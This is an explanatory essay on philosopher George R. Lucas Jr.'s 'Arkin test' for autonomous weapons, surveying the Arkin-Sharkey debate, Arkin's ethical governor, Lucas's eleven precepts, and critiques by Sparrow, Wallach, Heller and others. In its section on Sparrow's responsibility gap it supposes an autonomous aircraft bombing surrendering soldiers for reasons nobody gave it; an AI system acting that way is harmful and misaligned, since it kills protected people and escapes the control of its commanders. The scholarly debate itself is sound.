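# George R. Lucas Jr.'s "Arkin Test" and the Engineering Ethics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons

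## The dispute over armed robots that Lucas entered

George R. Lucas Jr., an American philosopher at the US Naval Academy and the Naval Postgraduate School, argued in the early 2010s that armed robots need to be safe and reliable and to comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers doing the same task, but do not need moral faculties. He named this standard the "Arkin test" after the roboticist Ronald Arkin.

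Lucas was a professor of philosophy at Santa Clara University before he went to work for the Navy. The test's name dates from his 2011 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, "Industrial Challenges of Military Robotics". He followed it with a chapter, "Engineering, Ethics & Industry: The Moral Challenges of Lethal Autonomy", in Strawser's anthology *Killing by Remote Control* (2013). *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (2013), an essay for the *Utah Law Review*, gives the test its full wording and places it among eleven precepts for people who design, buy and use unmanned systems. *Automated warfare* (2014) covers the same material, with more on border patrol and policing. His book *Law, Ethics and Emerging Military Technologies* (2023) discusses the professional duties of engineers and officers.

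Lucas called the dispute the "Arkin-Sharkey debate", after two articles in the 2010 volume of the *Journal of Military Ethics*. Arkin, who ran a robot laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought that machines could one day fight more lawfully than people do. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, replied in *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010) that automated killing risked breaching the law of war. Lucas co-wrote *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (2011) with Marchant, Allenby, Arkin and others, and Sharkey thanked him for comments on a draft of *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), which calls for a ban.

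An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy, as Sharkey describes it, loiters in the air until it detects a radar signal, looks the signal up in a database and dives on the radar if it is not friendly. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in war. It forbids, for instance, shooting a soldier who has surrendered. Distinction is the duty under that law to attack only combatants and military objects, so a patrol may fire on a mortar crew but not on the farmer whose field the crew has taken over. Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain, so a commander may not bring down a full apartment block to kill one sniper on the roof. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use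 force, and they are often tighter than the law. Lucas imagines a submarine captain whose standing orders require him to call headquarters before he follows an intruder into a closed marine sanctuary.

### Arkin's case: soldiers set a low bar

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin argues that soldiers often break the laws of war, citing among other evidence a US Army survey of troops in Iraq. They do so, he says, because units that have lost friends want revenge, commanders rotate out too quickly, orders are unclear, superiors want a high body count, and some men enjoy killing. He concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people, even after training, to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of a battlefield.

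By this argument, a machine can be imperfect as long as it does better than the soldiers it replaces, because fewer civilians will then die. The argument is hard to dismiss because anyone who objects that robots will kill innocent people has to say how many the soldiers would have killed in their place.

Arkin gives six reasons to think robots could behave more ethically in war than human soldiers. The one that depends least on future technology is that a robot has no life to protect. A nineteen-year-old soldier at a checkpoint who cannot tell whether an approaching car holds a bomb or a family must weigh his own death against theirs. A robot can wait, because an explosion would destroy only the robot. Robots can also be built without the fear and anger that push soldiers toward crimes. They could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", psychologists' term for the habit under stress of forcing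 new facts to fit old expectations, which may have contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Two more reasons are forecasts. Arkin expected robots to carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, such as radar that penetrates walls, and to combine information from many sources far faster than a person could before firing. Finally, a robot in a mixed team could watch everyone's conduct and report violations honestly, and soldiers who know that it is recording may behave better. (An unarmed robot could do that job just as well.)

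Some items on the list are stronger than others. When a Pentagon official praised robots for feeling no hunger or fear and never forgetting their orders, Sharkey answered that all of this is equally true of a landmine and of his washing machine. The absence of human failings does not make a machine competent. A robot would differ from a landmine in its ability to see and to discriminate, but Arkin's claims about that ability were predictions. He was fairly open about this. He called himself "convinced" that robots can outperform soldiers ethically, yet wrote a few pages later that it was too early to tell whether the effort would succeed. In a chapter for UNODA (2017), the United Nations disarmament office, he still estimated that such technology was a decade or two from battlefield use.

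### How the ethical governor would check an attack

Arkin did have a design. With money from the US Army Research Office his laboratory wrote prototype software for an "ethical governor", borrowing the name from the device with which James Watt kept steam engines within safe limits. As Arkin, Ulam and Wagner explain in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), the governor sits between the control software, which proposes actions, and the hardware that carries them out. It runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and somebody has accepted responsibility. A proposal to fire then goes through these steps:

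1. Software turns data from the sensors, the mission file and outside intelligence into true-or-false statements: this is an identified enemy, he is inside the permitted zone, he is near a medical facility.
2. If the identification falls short of a set level of certainty, the robot holds fire. It may maneuver for a better look.
3. The governor goes through a list of prohibitions coded from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. A single match blocks the shot. If the target has surrendered or lies wounded, the robot calls friendly troops to take a prisoner.
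4. It looks for an obligation, meaning a rule of engagement that requires this attack. Without one, the robot does not fire.
5. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least civilian damage. If no combination satisfies proportionality, the robot does not fire.
6. A software gate passes the command to the weapon. If a prohibition blocked the shot in step 3, the governor reports which one, so that the planning software and the human operator can respond.

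Write D for "target sufficiently identified", F for each prohibition that applies, O for each obligation that applies and P for "proportionality achieved". The robot may fire only if the following is true:

D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P

The design is cautious in most respects, because the weapon does not fire if any step fails. But a prohibition blocks the weapon only when there is evidence that it applies, so the governor does not account for a clinic that the sensors miss and the map omits.

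Arkin and colleagues tested the prototype in simulation. In one run, loosely modeled on a real event, a drone found a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The control software proposed to fire, but the governor matched the cemetery to a rule protecting cultural landmarks, blocked the attack and reported the reason. The run showed that the rule-checking worked, but it didn't test whether a drone could recognize the soldiers or the cemetery, because the simulation supplied that information. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that, in most situations, the technology of the time could not accurately identify targets amid the confusion of battle.

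A companion program, the "ethical adaptor", responded to mistakes after an attack. It kept a running total labeled guilt, which rose when an attack did more harm than the robot had predicted. As the total rose, the program switched off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. In one simulated strike, two civilians died and a building suffered heavy damage, neither predicted by the robot. The program added 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75 points, on a scale where 100 shut down every weapon. The factor 0.75 reflected the importance of the mission. The 2 stood for the two deaths, the 50 for civilian deaths beyond what the target justified, and the 25 for excess damage to buildings. Arkin and his co-authors said that these numbers were arbitrary and that the robot felt nothing.

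### Sharkey's three technical objections

Sharkey objected that the governor is a "back-end system", relying entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. He gave three reasons to doubt that anyone would build them well enough to satisfy the principle of distinction.

One problem was sensing. With cameras, infrared, sonar and lasers, a robot might be able to detect that something is a human being, but not much more. The Harpy can recognize a hostile radar but not whether it stands on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school. Face recognition worked in laboratories on still faces, but British teenagers were defeating surveillance cameras by putting their hoods up. These were limits of the equipment available in 2012, and better equipment could overcome them.

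Sharkey's more fundamental objection is about definitions. In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey (2012) observes that a programmer can easily write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the instruction is useless unless the computer has a precise definition of "civilian", which the law does not supply. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense. The 1977 protocol that supplements it defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and says that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt.

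That last clause gives Arkin some support, because a machine that has no need to protect itself can treat every doubtful case as a civilian, though it would still have to recognize which cases are doubtful. Sharkey also assumes that a programmer must define the concept explicitly. Software that learns from labeled pictures needs no written definition, which weakens his point somewhat, but people still have to label the pictures, and a picture of a man with a rifle does not show whether he is an insurgent or a shepherd guarding his flock.

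Sharkey argued that even with perfect sensors and enemies in uniform, a robot would lack the common-sense understanding of other people's intentions that soldiers use all the time. He imagined a robot killing a little girl who points her ice cream at it to offer it some. He also mentioned children forced to carry empty rifles, and insurgents burying their dead. The burial is close to Arkin's own test case, in which the governor blocked an attack on the mourners because the cemetery was a protected place. That rule would not stop an attack on the same funeral in an ordinary field.

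Sharkey suspected that human-level judgment of this kind "may be computationally intractable", meaning that no practical amount of computing would produce it. He did not prove this, and he granted in a footnote that some unforeseen advance could change his mind. His suspicion dates from 2012 and should carry little weight today. He also made the more modest claim that nobody had shown a machine applying distinction as well as a soldier. That put the burden of proof on the builders, and Arkin had not met it.

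Sharkey made a related point about proportionality. He distinguished the easy problem of choosing the weapon and aim that do the least damage from the hard problem of deciding whether to attack at all. The governor's search addresses the easy problem. Near a school with 200 children, such software might mean that fifty die instead of all of them. Sharkey wanted an accountable human commander to decide the hard problem, because the law offers no scale for weighing children against military advantage.

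### Does it help to feel nothing?

Human Rights Watch (2012) brought the argument to a wider public that November with a fifty-page report, *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. The report argued that fully autonomous weapons would lack compassion and other human qualities that check the killing of civilians, whereas Arkin saw soldiers' emotions as a cause of atrocities. Sharkey had made both points, that a robot cannot feel anger or a desire for revenge and that it cannot feel sympathy, empathy or remorse either.

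Arkin and Sharkey both cite the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who reported after the Second World War that only about 15 to 20 percent of American riflemen had fired at the enemy. Sharkey notes that other scholars have sharply criticized Marshall's methods, though studies of earlier battles also suggest that many soldiers are reluctant to kill. Arkin lists the finding among human failings, as a sign of how hard it is to produce "true warfighters". A critic of autonomous weapons could see the same reluctance as a human strength. The evidence does not show whether anger causes more killings than pity prevents. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because killings done in anger leave bodies and witnesses, while those prevented by pity usually leave no record.

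Arkin and colleagues replied that a robot that strictly obeys the law of armed conflict does "exhibit compassion", because the law already requires mercy toward civilians, the wounded and prisoners. Sharkey retorted that by this reasoning his refrigerator is compassionate, because it has never stopped his children from taking food. More seriously, the reply covers only legal checks on killing, while Human Rights Watch was also worried about non-legal ones. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy conscript who is bathing in a river, but he may also choose not to. A robot that follows the law perfectly has no reason to spare the conscript unless someone writes one into its orders.

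### The assumption Lucas rejected

Much of this dispute was about whether a machine could be moral or humane. Arkin hoped so and gave his software names like "ethical governor" and "guilt". Human Rights Watch answered that machines have no humanity to draw on. Sharkey was only partly concerned with this question. He thought "guilt" was a misleading label for what he would have called a "weapons disabler", and he pointed out that the law requires only that machines be used with restraint and respect for humanity, not that they be ethical or humane themselves. He suggested that Arkin's project would be more useful as a set of safety constraints to reduce civilian casualties. He still favored a ban because he did not believe that anyone could build enough control into the machines.

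Lucas agreed with Sharkey that the moral vocabulary was a distraction but drew the opposite conclusion about the weapons. "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical," he wrote, and he called computer models of moral reasoning a "futuristic and highly speculative enterprise". *Can a machine have a conscience?*, the Markkula Center's summary of a talk he gave at Santa Clara, reports that he answered the title question with a definite no. He thought it more useful to ask whether engineers could design a robot to comply with the laws of war and the demands of morality, and he answered that question with a maybe.

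## What the Arkin test requires and why it leaves out machine morality

If robots need only obey the law, Lucas's Arkin test, the fifth of his eleven precepts, sets how well they must obey it. Under the test, a military may use a machine alongside its soldiers or in their place once someone can show that it obeys the relevant laws and rules of engagement "as (or even more) reliably and consistently as human agents under similar circumstances." The same standard applies to police and border forces.

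Only a machine's conduct counts in the Arkin test. An inspector would check whom the machine fired on, whom it spared, and whether the law and its orders allowed that. As in Arkin's argument, the standard is human conduct, so a machine can pass even if it sometimes kills civilians unlawfully. The precept does not specify which people to compare it with, and the troops whose conduct in Iraq alarmed Arkin would set a lower standard than a well-led platoon.

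The phrase "similar circumstances" limits the result to the task tested. If a machine matches submarine crews in the open ocean, that doesn't show how it would behave in a street market. Lucas doesn't define "reliably" or "consistently", but they presumably rule out different faults. A robot that fired lawfully all day and wrongly at dusk might break the law no more often over a year than soldiers do, but it wouldn't be consistent. Because someone must show that the machine complies, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to use it, as Sharkey wanted.

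### A Turing test for weapons

Lucas compared his standard with the Turing test, since neither requires anyone to settle what goes on inside the machine. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if a person exchanging typed messages with it cannot tell it from a human being. Lucas thought a robot complied well enough once its behavior in a given setting was indistinguishable from a human's, or better.

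The comparison is loose, though, because a robot that never broke the law would pass the Arkin test even though it would be easy to tell apart from a platoon of soldiers. A perfect imitation of the platoon would include its crimes. Taken literally, the precept would let an army use a robot that shot prisoners as often as soldiers do. Lucas could reply that he also wanted engineers to program the robot to follow the law, so the human benchmark excuses only errors. That reading is more sensible, but it leaves open whether a robot's errors may be as numerous as soldiers' errors and crimes combined.

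Lucas admitted in a footnote that it was "somewhat misleading" to call this a test of robot "morality", since it concerns compliance with law and not moral judgment. The name is also a little odd, because Arkin wanted to give robots a working substitute for guilt, and Lucas kept Arkin's comparison with soldiers but left out that substitute.

Others had borrowed from Turing before Lucas published the full wording of the Arkin test. In 2008 Chris Elliott, a barrister and engineer, suggested a "military Turing test", which Engadget described in *Military Turing test to make autonomous war robots legal?* Elliott reasoned that weapons that cannot tell civilians from military targets are illegal, so an autonomous weapon might be legal if it passed a test of that ability. Such a test covers distinction but not proportionality, because a robot could pass it and still destroy an apartment block to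 kill one correctly identified sniper.

The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman set the bar much higher. Opinio Juris' *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, a blog post announcing their paper of the same name, describes an "ethical Turing Test" in which a robot must be indistinguishable from a "morally ideal" human counterpart, a standard few soldiers would meet. In the paper, Anderson and Waxman (2012) suggest asking what we would require of a human soldier doing the same job. An army requires every soldier to obey the law fully, but not every soldier does. The Arkin test, as Lucas worded it, compares robots with how soldiers actually behave.

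Anderson and Waxman also warned against starting from an imagined, finished robot soldier, because automation comes in small steps. Engineers automate a fighter's flight controls to keep up with enemy aircraft, and then have to automate its weapons to keep up with the controls. Lucas's standard suits this gradual process fairly well, since testers can apply it to one task at a time.

### When permission becomes duty

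Four other precepts lead up to the test. Precept 1 holds that a lawful and justified mission does not become wrong merely because software replaces the pilot. Lucas makes exceptions for weapons that treaties already ban, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that are evil in themselves.

Under Precept 2, a military owes its own people every possible reduction of risk on a lawful mission. Lucas took this from Strawser, who argued that it is wrong to order someone to run unnecessary lethal risks. Under Precept 3, a military owes its enemies no similar duty. Lucas had in mind critics who call drones unfair, and he thought they were treating war as a kind of medieval jousting. He worded the precept on the assumption that the enemy's cause is unlawful, and his examples are the Taliban and drug cartels. In a war between two states that both claim self-defense, each would say that the other's cause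 is unlawful. This weakens the test only slightly, because the law of armed conflict limits whom a robot may attack, whichever side is in the right.

Precept 4 obliges forces to use whichever available means promise the closest compliance with the law and the rules of engagement. Lucas combines this with the duty to reduce risk, and concludes that using a machine is "morally required" when it promises both better compliance and less danger to one's own side. Write C for compliance and R for risk to one's own forces, with m for the machine and h for the humans it would replace:

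Permitted if Cₘ ≥ Cₕ

Required if Cₘ > Cₕ and Rₘ < Rₕ

Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly fire on 4 of every 10,000 cars.

- **Forbidden:** A robot wrongly fires on 6. The army may not use it, even if it would save soldiers' lives, because the soldiers comply better.
- **Permitted:** A robot wrongly fires on 4 and needs a crew beside it, exposed to the same bombs. The army may use it or leave it in the depot.
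- **Required:** A robot wrongly fires on 2 and lets the soldiers stay behind a wall. Keeping them at the barrier would now be wrong.

The precepts do not fit together perfectly. If a robot wrongly fires on 4 cars but spares the crew, the Arkin test merely permits its use, while the duty to minimize soldiers' risk seems to require it. Lucas also sets a stricter standard for permission, which depends on what someone can show about the machine, than for the duty, which depends on what its performance "promises". The safe reading is that a machine must meet the test for permission before the duty applies, since otherwise unproven claims about a machine could create an obligation to use it.

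Whether any such duty exists in law is disputed. Anderson and Waxman understood the US military to treat choosing the most discriminating weapon as humanitarian policy, subject to cost and availability, rather than a legal obligation. Heller (2023) disagrees, arguing in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which demands "constant care" to spare civilians, would require a state to use an autonomous weapon if doing so reduced civilian casualties. The United States has not joined that protocol. Even Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings and a critic of these weapons, granted in 2013 that there could be an obligation to use robots that complied with the law better than people did. Lucas's duty is moral, so the American position does not refute it, but a commander who ignored it might break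 no law.

### The submarine that calls headquarters

Lucas begins his case for leaving machine morality out of the test by objecting that people use "unethical" in different senses. They may mean that a weapon offends their intuitions, leads to bad results or breaks the law, so they misunderstand one another. Many engineers hear such criticism only as hostility to technology. Lucas wanted the main ethical concerns written into design specifications, which engineers would either meet or keep working on.

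In his best example, Lucas imagines a reconnaissance mission near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims as the Diaoyu. A crewed vessel acts as the command center for several unmanned submarines. One of them finds a foreign submarine surveying the seabed for mining, and the intruder flees into a closed marine sanctuary under a third country's control. A human captain would be torn between his mission to track the intruder and the law that keeps him out of the sanctuary. His standing orders require him to ask headquarters for clearance or give up the chase, so he does not have to resolve the conflict himself.

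Lucas thinks programmers could "relatively easily" give the robot the same script. It would compare its course with the sanctuary's boundary, stop before crossing and ask headquarters for clearance. It would continue the pursuit only if clearance came. Radio travels badly through seawater, so the robot might often get no reply, in which case it would lose the intruder but stay within the law.

The robot needs no conscience here because the people who wrote its orders have already done the moral reasoning. Its job is also easy, because the sanctuary's boundary is marked on a chart and a reconnaissance robot does not have to decide whether to kill anyone. Telling civilians from combatants is harder because no chart marks the difference. Even in this easy job, the robot's instructions don't cover every situation. If the intruding vessel caught fire and its crew went into the water, a human captain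 would see that the chase was over, but the robot would continue it unless a programmer had anticipated a fire.

Lucas made the same case at Santa Clara in September 2013. "Machines don't care," he said, according to *Robot Morality*, the technology website Viodi's account of the talk. He said machines have no emotions, conscience or self-regard and need none of these to comply with basic law and morality. He advised engineers to set aside the more ambitious goals of artificial intelligence, start with a simple machine of a kind they already understood, and learn from the result.

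In *Robot Morality*, his summary for the Markkula Center, Green adds that Lucas contrasted philosophers, who love borderline cases, with engineers, who start with what is easy. Lucas's examples of easy jobs were reconnaissance and guarding areas where people are not supposed to be. He considered ground fighting in Afghanistan beyond any autonomous robot of the time. He also said he did not want to give his Roomba vacuum cleaner a pistol, and thought it highly unlikely that robots would get more authority than human commanders have.

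At the talk, Lucas was more specific about the human benchmark. He said a robot that detects an AK-47 should behave like the least experienced member of the armed forces, such as a newly recruited private, who is expected to follow the rules of engagement. This standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because any private can recognize a frightened child or a man trying to surrender, and Sharkey thought machines lacked these abilities. A private also has a sergeant nearby, so a robot that matches a private only while someone supervises it has not shown that it can work alone.

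Lucas explained less fully why nobody should want a moral machine. One reason may be his warning, which Green reports, that strong artificial intelligence would probably be unpredictable. A robot with its own moral judgment might refuse a lawful order, so commanders could not rely on it. But it might also refuse an unlawful one, as soldiers are supposed to. The most serious drawback of leaving morality out seems to me to be that a government planning a massacre would face one less obstacle, because Lucas's robot would refuse only if its programming already ruled out the act.

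### Moral objections to a machine that passes

Some critics would object even to a robot that obeyed the law perfectly. Heyns wrote that a machine, "bloodless and without morality or mortality", cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill, even if it is more accurate than a person. On this view, if people are to be killed, they have a right to have that decision made by someone who understands what killing means, and a robot reduces them to data.

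Heller replies that the people who set the robot's targeting rules make the decision to kill, not the robot, and that people make the same kind of decision with older weapons that nobody calls undignified. A helicopter crew that drops a Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, sends it after any submarine within range. The crew of a B-52 at 25,000 feet cannot see the faces of the people below. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, suspects that the dignity argument romanticizes war, and points to the nearly 60,000 British casualties on the first day of the Somme.

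These comparisons show that critics are inconsistent if they accept the bomber and reject the robot, though they could restore consistency by condemning both. Horowitz also points out that a successor to the Harpy that could check whether a radar stood on a hospital would protect civilians better, but would take over a judgment that now belongs to the person who launches the weapon. Better compliance can therefore make the affront to dignity worse. A machine that passed the Arkin test would still face the dignity objection, and Heller concedes that "there is no way to rebut such arguments", because one either accepts their premises or does not.

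Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, argues in *Terminating the Terminator* (2013) that machines that pick targets and start attacks are *mala in se*, evil in themselves, like rape and biological weapons, which would rule them out before any testing. His reasons are that machines lack empathy and cannot apply distinction and proportionality, and that nobody can hold a machine responsible. If he is right, these weapons fall under the exception in Precept 1, and Lucas accepts that his own argument about mission legality would then be moot.

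Lucas answered that the analogy with rape was not obvious and that the point about responsibility was largely discredited. He agreed that a machine cannot answer for its actions, but thought it enough that the people behind it can. Wallach's case is also weak because rape is wrong however carefully someone commits it, whereas a machine that passed the Arkin test would disprove the claim that machines cannot apply distinction and proportionality. Wallach called such machines "highly speculative" and said that war was no place to test speculation. That is a good reason to wait, but it does not show that the weapons are evil in themselves.

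Wallach later softened the position. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017), he applies the label to offensive weapons, allows exceptions for missile defense and probably for protecting refugees, and adds that future technology may justify more. His principle that only moral agents should make life-and-death decisions, which is close to the dignity objection, would still stand if a machine passed the Arkin test.

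Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, raises a different problem. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman 2024) distinguishes complying with a rule from following it. An agent complies with a rule if its behavior matches the rule, but to follow the rule it must also accept it and act because of it. Schieman wore shoes while typing the article, so he complied with a possible rule requiring shoes at the computer. He was not following that rule, because no such rule explained why he wore them.

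Schieman argues that following the law of armed conflict is harder than it looks. Some rules are as concrete as a computer command, but others are very abstract, such as a duty to take "all reasonable precautions", which depends almost entirely on what "reasonable" means. Rules also have to be read together. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross, but rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that seemed to be collecting the wounded, because insurgents used such vehicles to recover weapons. A soldier has to know both rules and the reasons behind them.

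Lucas can reply that whether a robot followed the rule or merely complied with it makes no difference to a civilian it kills. Schieman partly agrees. He grants that everyone might be better off with machines that complied without any grasp of the law than with human soldiers. But he worries that a machine that learns from examples of lawful conduct might learn something very close to "never target civilians", such as "do not target civilians in situations like these", and that nobody could tell the difference until the situation changed.

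Schieman's objection is more a doubt about evidence than a moral one, and it bears directly on Lucas's requirement that someone show that the machine complies. A good record in tested conditions supports use in similar ones, as the precept says, but wars keep producing new conditions. Schieman also relied on the brittleness of the learning systems he knew, which is weak evidence about later ones. If testers could show that a machine handled unfamiliar cases as well as soldiers do, little of his objection would remain except the view that whoever chooses who dies should understand the law.

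Passing the test might strengthen the objection that governments may go to war more readily if robots spare soldiers and civilians alike. Heller, who rejects the dignity argument, finds this the most persuasive case against autonomous weapons, though he notes that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. Anderson and Waxman reply that giving up safer weapons to discourage leaders from fighting amounts to holding soldiers and civilians hostage. Their reply is persuasive once a war has begun but weaker beforehand, because halving the civilian deaths in each war saves nobody overall if governments fight twice as many wars.

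## What engineers, manufacturers and commanders must answer for

Because a machine cannot answer for an unlawful killing, Lucas places responsibility on the people who design, test, buy and use the machine.

Lucas was especially hard on engineers. In his chapter for *Killing by Remote Control*, he called it "professionally inexcusable" for people who build military robots to remain "unaware, unconcerned, and uninvolved" in research on these problems. The philosopher John Sullins quotes the charge approvingly in *Drones in the Crosshairs* (2013), his review of the anthology for The Philosophers' Magazine. Lucas was asking engineers to do more than deliver what the customer ordered. Someone who writes target-recognition software would have to know the law of armed conflict well enough to test for breaches of it, and could not leave that to the army's lawyers. Most American software engineers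 have no license to lose, so a charge of bad professional ethics has few consequences for them, but several of Lucas's precepts add penalties.

### One wrongful strike, two investigations

Under Precept 6, nobody may leave the decision to attack to an unmanned system without human oversight, and the system's operators stay accountable for the attack. Lucas credits the idea to Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants a ban. Under Precept 7, on due care, the work of developers and manufacturers is lawful and morally justifiable if they follow the earlier precepts in good faith and test rigorously for safety and reliability.

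If the machine still makes a reasonably foreseeable kind of mistake, Precept 8 applies product liability law, and the victims or their families receive full compensation. Precept 9 covers people who disregard the precepts willfully or through culpable ignorance, for instance by skipping tests or falsifying results. Lucas wants courts to try them for war crimes or criminal negligence, and he accepts the death penalty in places that have it.

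Suppose a company sells an army a robot to guard a checkpoint. One evening the robot mistakes the steel pipes on a car's roof rack for a rocket launcher and fires, killing a father and his daughter. An officer had posted the robot there, and an operator was watching its video feed but did not step in.

If the company tested the robot honestly, at all hours and with all sorts of loaded cars, and it made fewer mistakes than soldiers, the engineers have committed no offense. The company compensates the family for the deaths and the car. The officer and the operator are still accountable, so investigators would ask whether the tests covered that kind of checkpoint and whether the operator had time to stop the shot. If both did their jobs properly, nobody goes to prison.

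If the robot had fired on many cars with roof racks during trials at dusk, a test engineer had deleted those runs, and a manager who knew this had signed the report, both the engineer and the manager would face criminal trial. Lucas wrote Precept 8 for honest mistakes, but under ordinary liability law, fraud would hardly excuse the company from paying. The officer, who relied on the report, would not be criminally liable under Precept 9 unless he knew or should have known that it was false. The operator would have to answer the same questions as before.

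Because the strike is identical in both cases, only the test records show who is guilty. Yet Lucas does not say who should keep or check those records, and a company is poorly placed to judge trials of robots it wants to sell.

Under Lucas's Precept 11, everyone who develops, buys or uses these systems must attend a seminar of at least eight hours on the precepts, then sign a copy and file it with the authorities. Officials who buy the systems must also write benchmarks of human performance into the contracts. The signed copy is useful because an engineer could not later plead ignorance. But anyone who fails to comply becomes criminally liable for accidents in their own work, so an honest engineer who missed the seminar might face prosecution over a carefully tested part.

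Lucas also assumes that courts can already do most of this. Relatives of passengers on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down sued the US government and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis air-defense system. In 1992 a US appeals court dismissed the suit, holding that the law barred such claims because they arose from combat. The US government later paid compensation under a settlement with Iran. Lucas names the International Criminal Court as a place to try the worst offenders, but the United States, Russia and China do not belong to it, so it would struggle to prosecute engineers there.

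### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Better courts would not satisfy Robert Sparrow, a philosopher and another leader of Asaro's committee. In *Killer Robots* (2007) he imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have made clear that they want to surrender. In his example, the aircraft acts for reasons that nobody gave it, and not because of a malfunction.

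Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the aircraft itself could be blamed. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and the more it learns and decides for itself, the less they can predict or control what it does. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander did not order the attack on the column, and it would be unfair to hold him responsible for a choice he could not control. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense because it cannot suffer.

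So nobody can fairly be blamed, and this is called the responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths, because an army owes at least that to the people it kills. His argument applies even if robots make few mistakes. A pilot who bombed that column would be guilty of murder. An army that replaced its pilots with such aircraft might kill fewer prisoners, but nobody could fairly be blamed for some of those killings.

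Lucas replied that existing law already holds people and organizations accountable for recklessness or criminal negligence in the design, manufacture and use of unmanned systems. This closes much of the responsibility gap. Warning buyers does not excuse a company that never checked how its aircraft treats people who surrender. A commander who sends out a weapon he knows is unpredictable is reckless, because he is knowingly risking other people's lives. The more unpredictable the aircraft in Sparrow's example is, the easier it is to blame whoever launched it.

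The reply does not cover a death that nobody could have foreseen. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have anticipated, so nobody could be convicted for such a death. Product liability law can sometimes make a manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness, but Precept 8 covers only errors that "might reasonably and randomly be expected to occur". A company whose tests show 2 wrongful shots for every 10,000 cars can expect some deaths, even if it can't predict which ones, and it should pay for all of them. But if the robot does something that the tests gave no reason to expect, neither Precept 8 nor Precept 9 clearly applies. Lucas could fix this by making the manufacturer pay for every unlawful death, foreseen or not.

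Compensation still would not give the family anyone to blame. That alone is a weak reason to reject a machine that kills fewer civilians, since soldiers also make honest mistakes for which no court convicts anyone. Sparrow's objection is strongest when the machine does something that would be a crime if a soldier did it, because compensation is then a poor substitute for a trial.

How often this would happen depends on how many failures take everyone by surprise. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the 2012 version of the Pentagon's policy listed coding errors, lost communications, enemy cyberattacks and misunderstandings between people and machines among the causes of failure. A manufacturer that ignored one of these causes could not call the resulting death unforeseeable.

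### Must a machine that passes still have a supervisor?

A machine that passes the Arkin test may take a soldier's place, but under Precept 6 it may not decide on an attack alone. The two rules are compatible if the robot replaces a private rather than an officer. But "human oversight" can mean that a person approves every shot, or only that a person watches ten robots and can call them off. If someone has to approve every shot, the robot is not an autonomous weapon and much of the dispute no longer applies. If watching is enough, an armed version of Lucas's robot submarine would have to hold fire whenever it lost radio contact, because no one could call it off.

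Oversight can also reduce compliance with the law. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a robot working alone wrongly fires on 2 of every 10,000 cars, but that the number rises to 3 when a tired operator can overrule it. Precept 4 requires the closest available compliance with the law, so the operator should be removed, but Precept 6 requires him to stay. Lucas does not say which precept takes priority.

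The best reason to keep the operator is that he might catch a failure the tests missed, but he can do that only if he is actually checking. Sullins points out that an autonomous weapon, unlike a simple tool, communicates a preferred course of action to its operator. An operator who has four seconds to decide and knows the machine is usually right will probably agree with it. He would then be accountable for a decision he barely made, which is close to the unfairness Sparrow described.

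A related gap is that the due-care rule requires developers to comply with Precepts 1 to 5 but not Precept 6. A company could build a robot with no video link and no means of calling it off, test it thoroughly, and meet every requirement on that list. Lucas may have thought of oversight as the users' job, but users cannot supervise a machine that lacks the means for it. The omission may also be a slip, since Precept 8 refers to due care "as defined in Precept 6" when the definition is in Precept 7, and Precept 9 makes disregarding any of the precepts punishable. Lucas could fix this by adding Precept 6 to the list.

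### A treaty or a code of practice

Lucas offered his precepts as soft law, an approach he took from his 2011 article with Marchant and others. Soft law consists of principles and codes of practice that guide conduct but are not legally binding. The people who develop and use a technology write down what they consider acceptable and unacceptable, and agree on it as best practice in their field.

He thought a treaty ban premature and ill informed. Countries with little regard for international law would reject it, nobody could enforce it against them, and the failure would weaken respect for law in general. He added that the ban Human Rights Watch proposed in 2012 would hinder autonomous robots meant for disaster relief.

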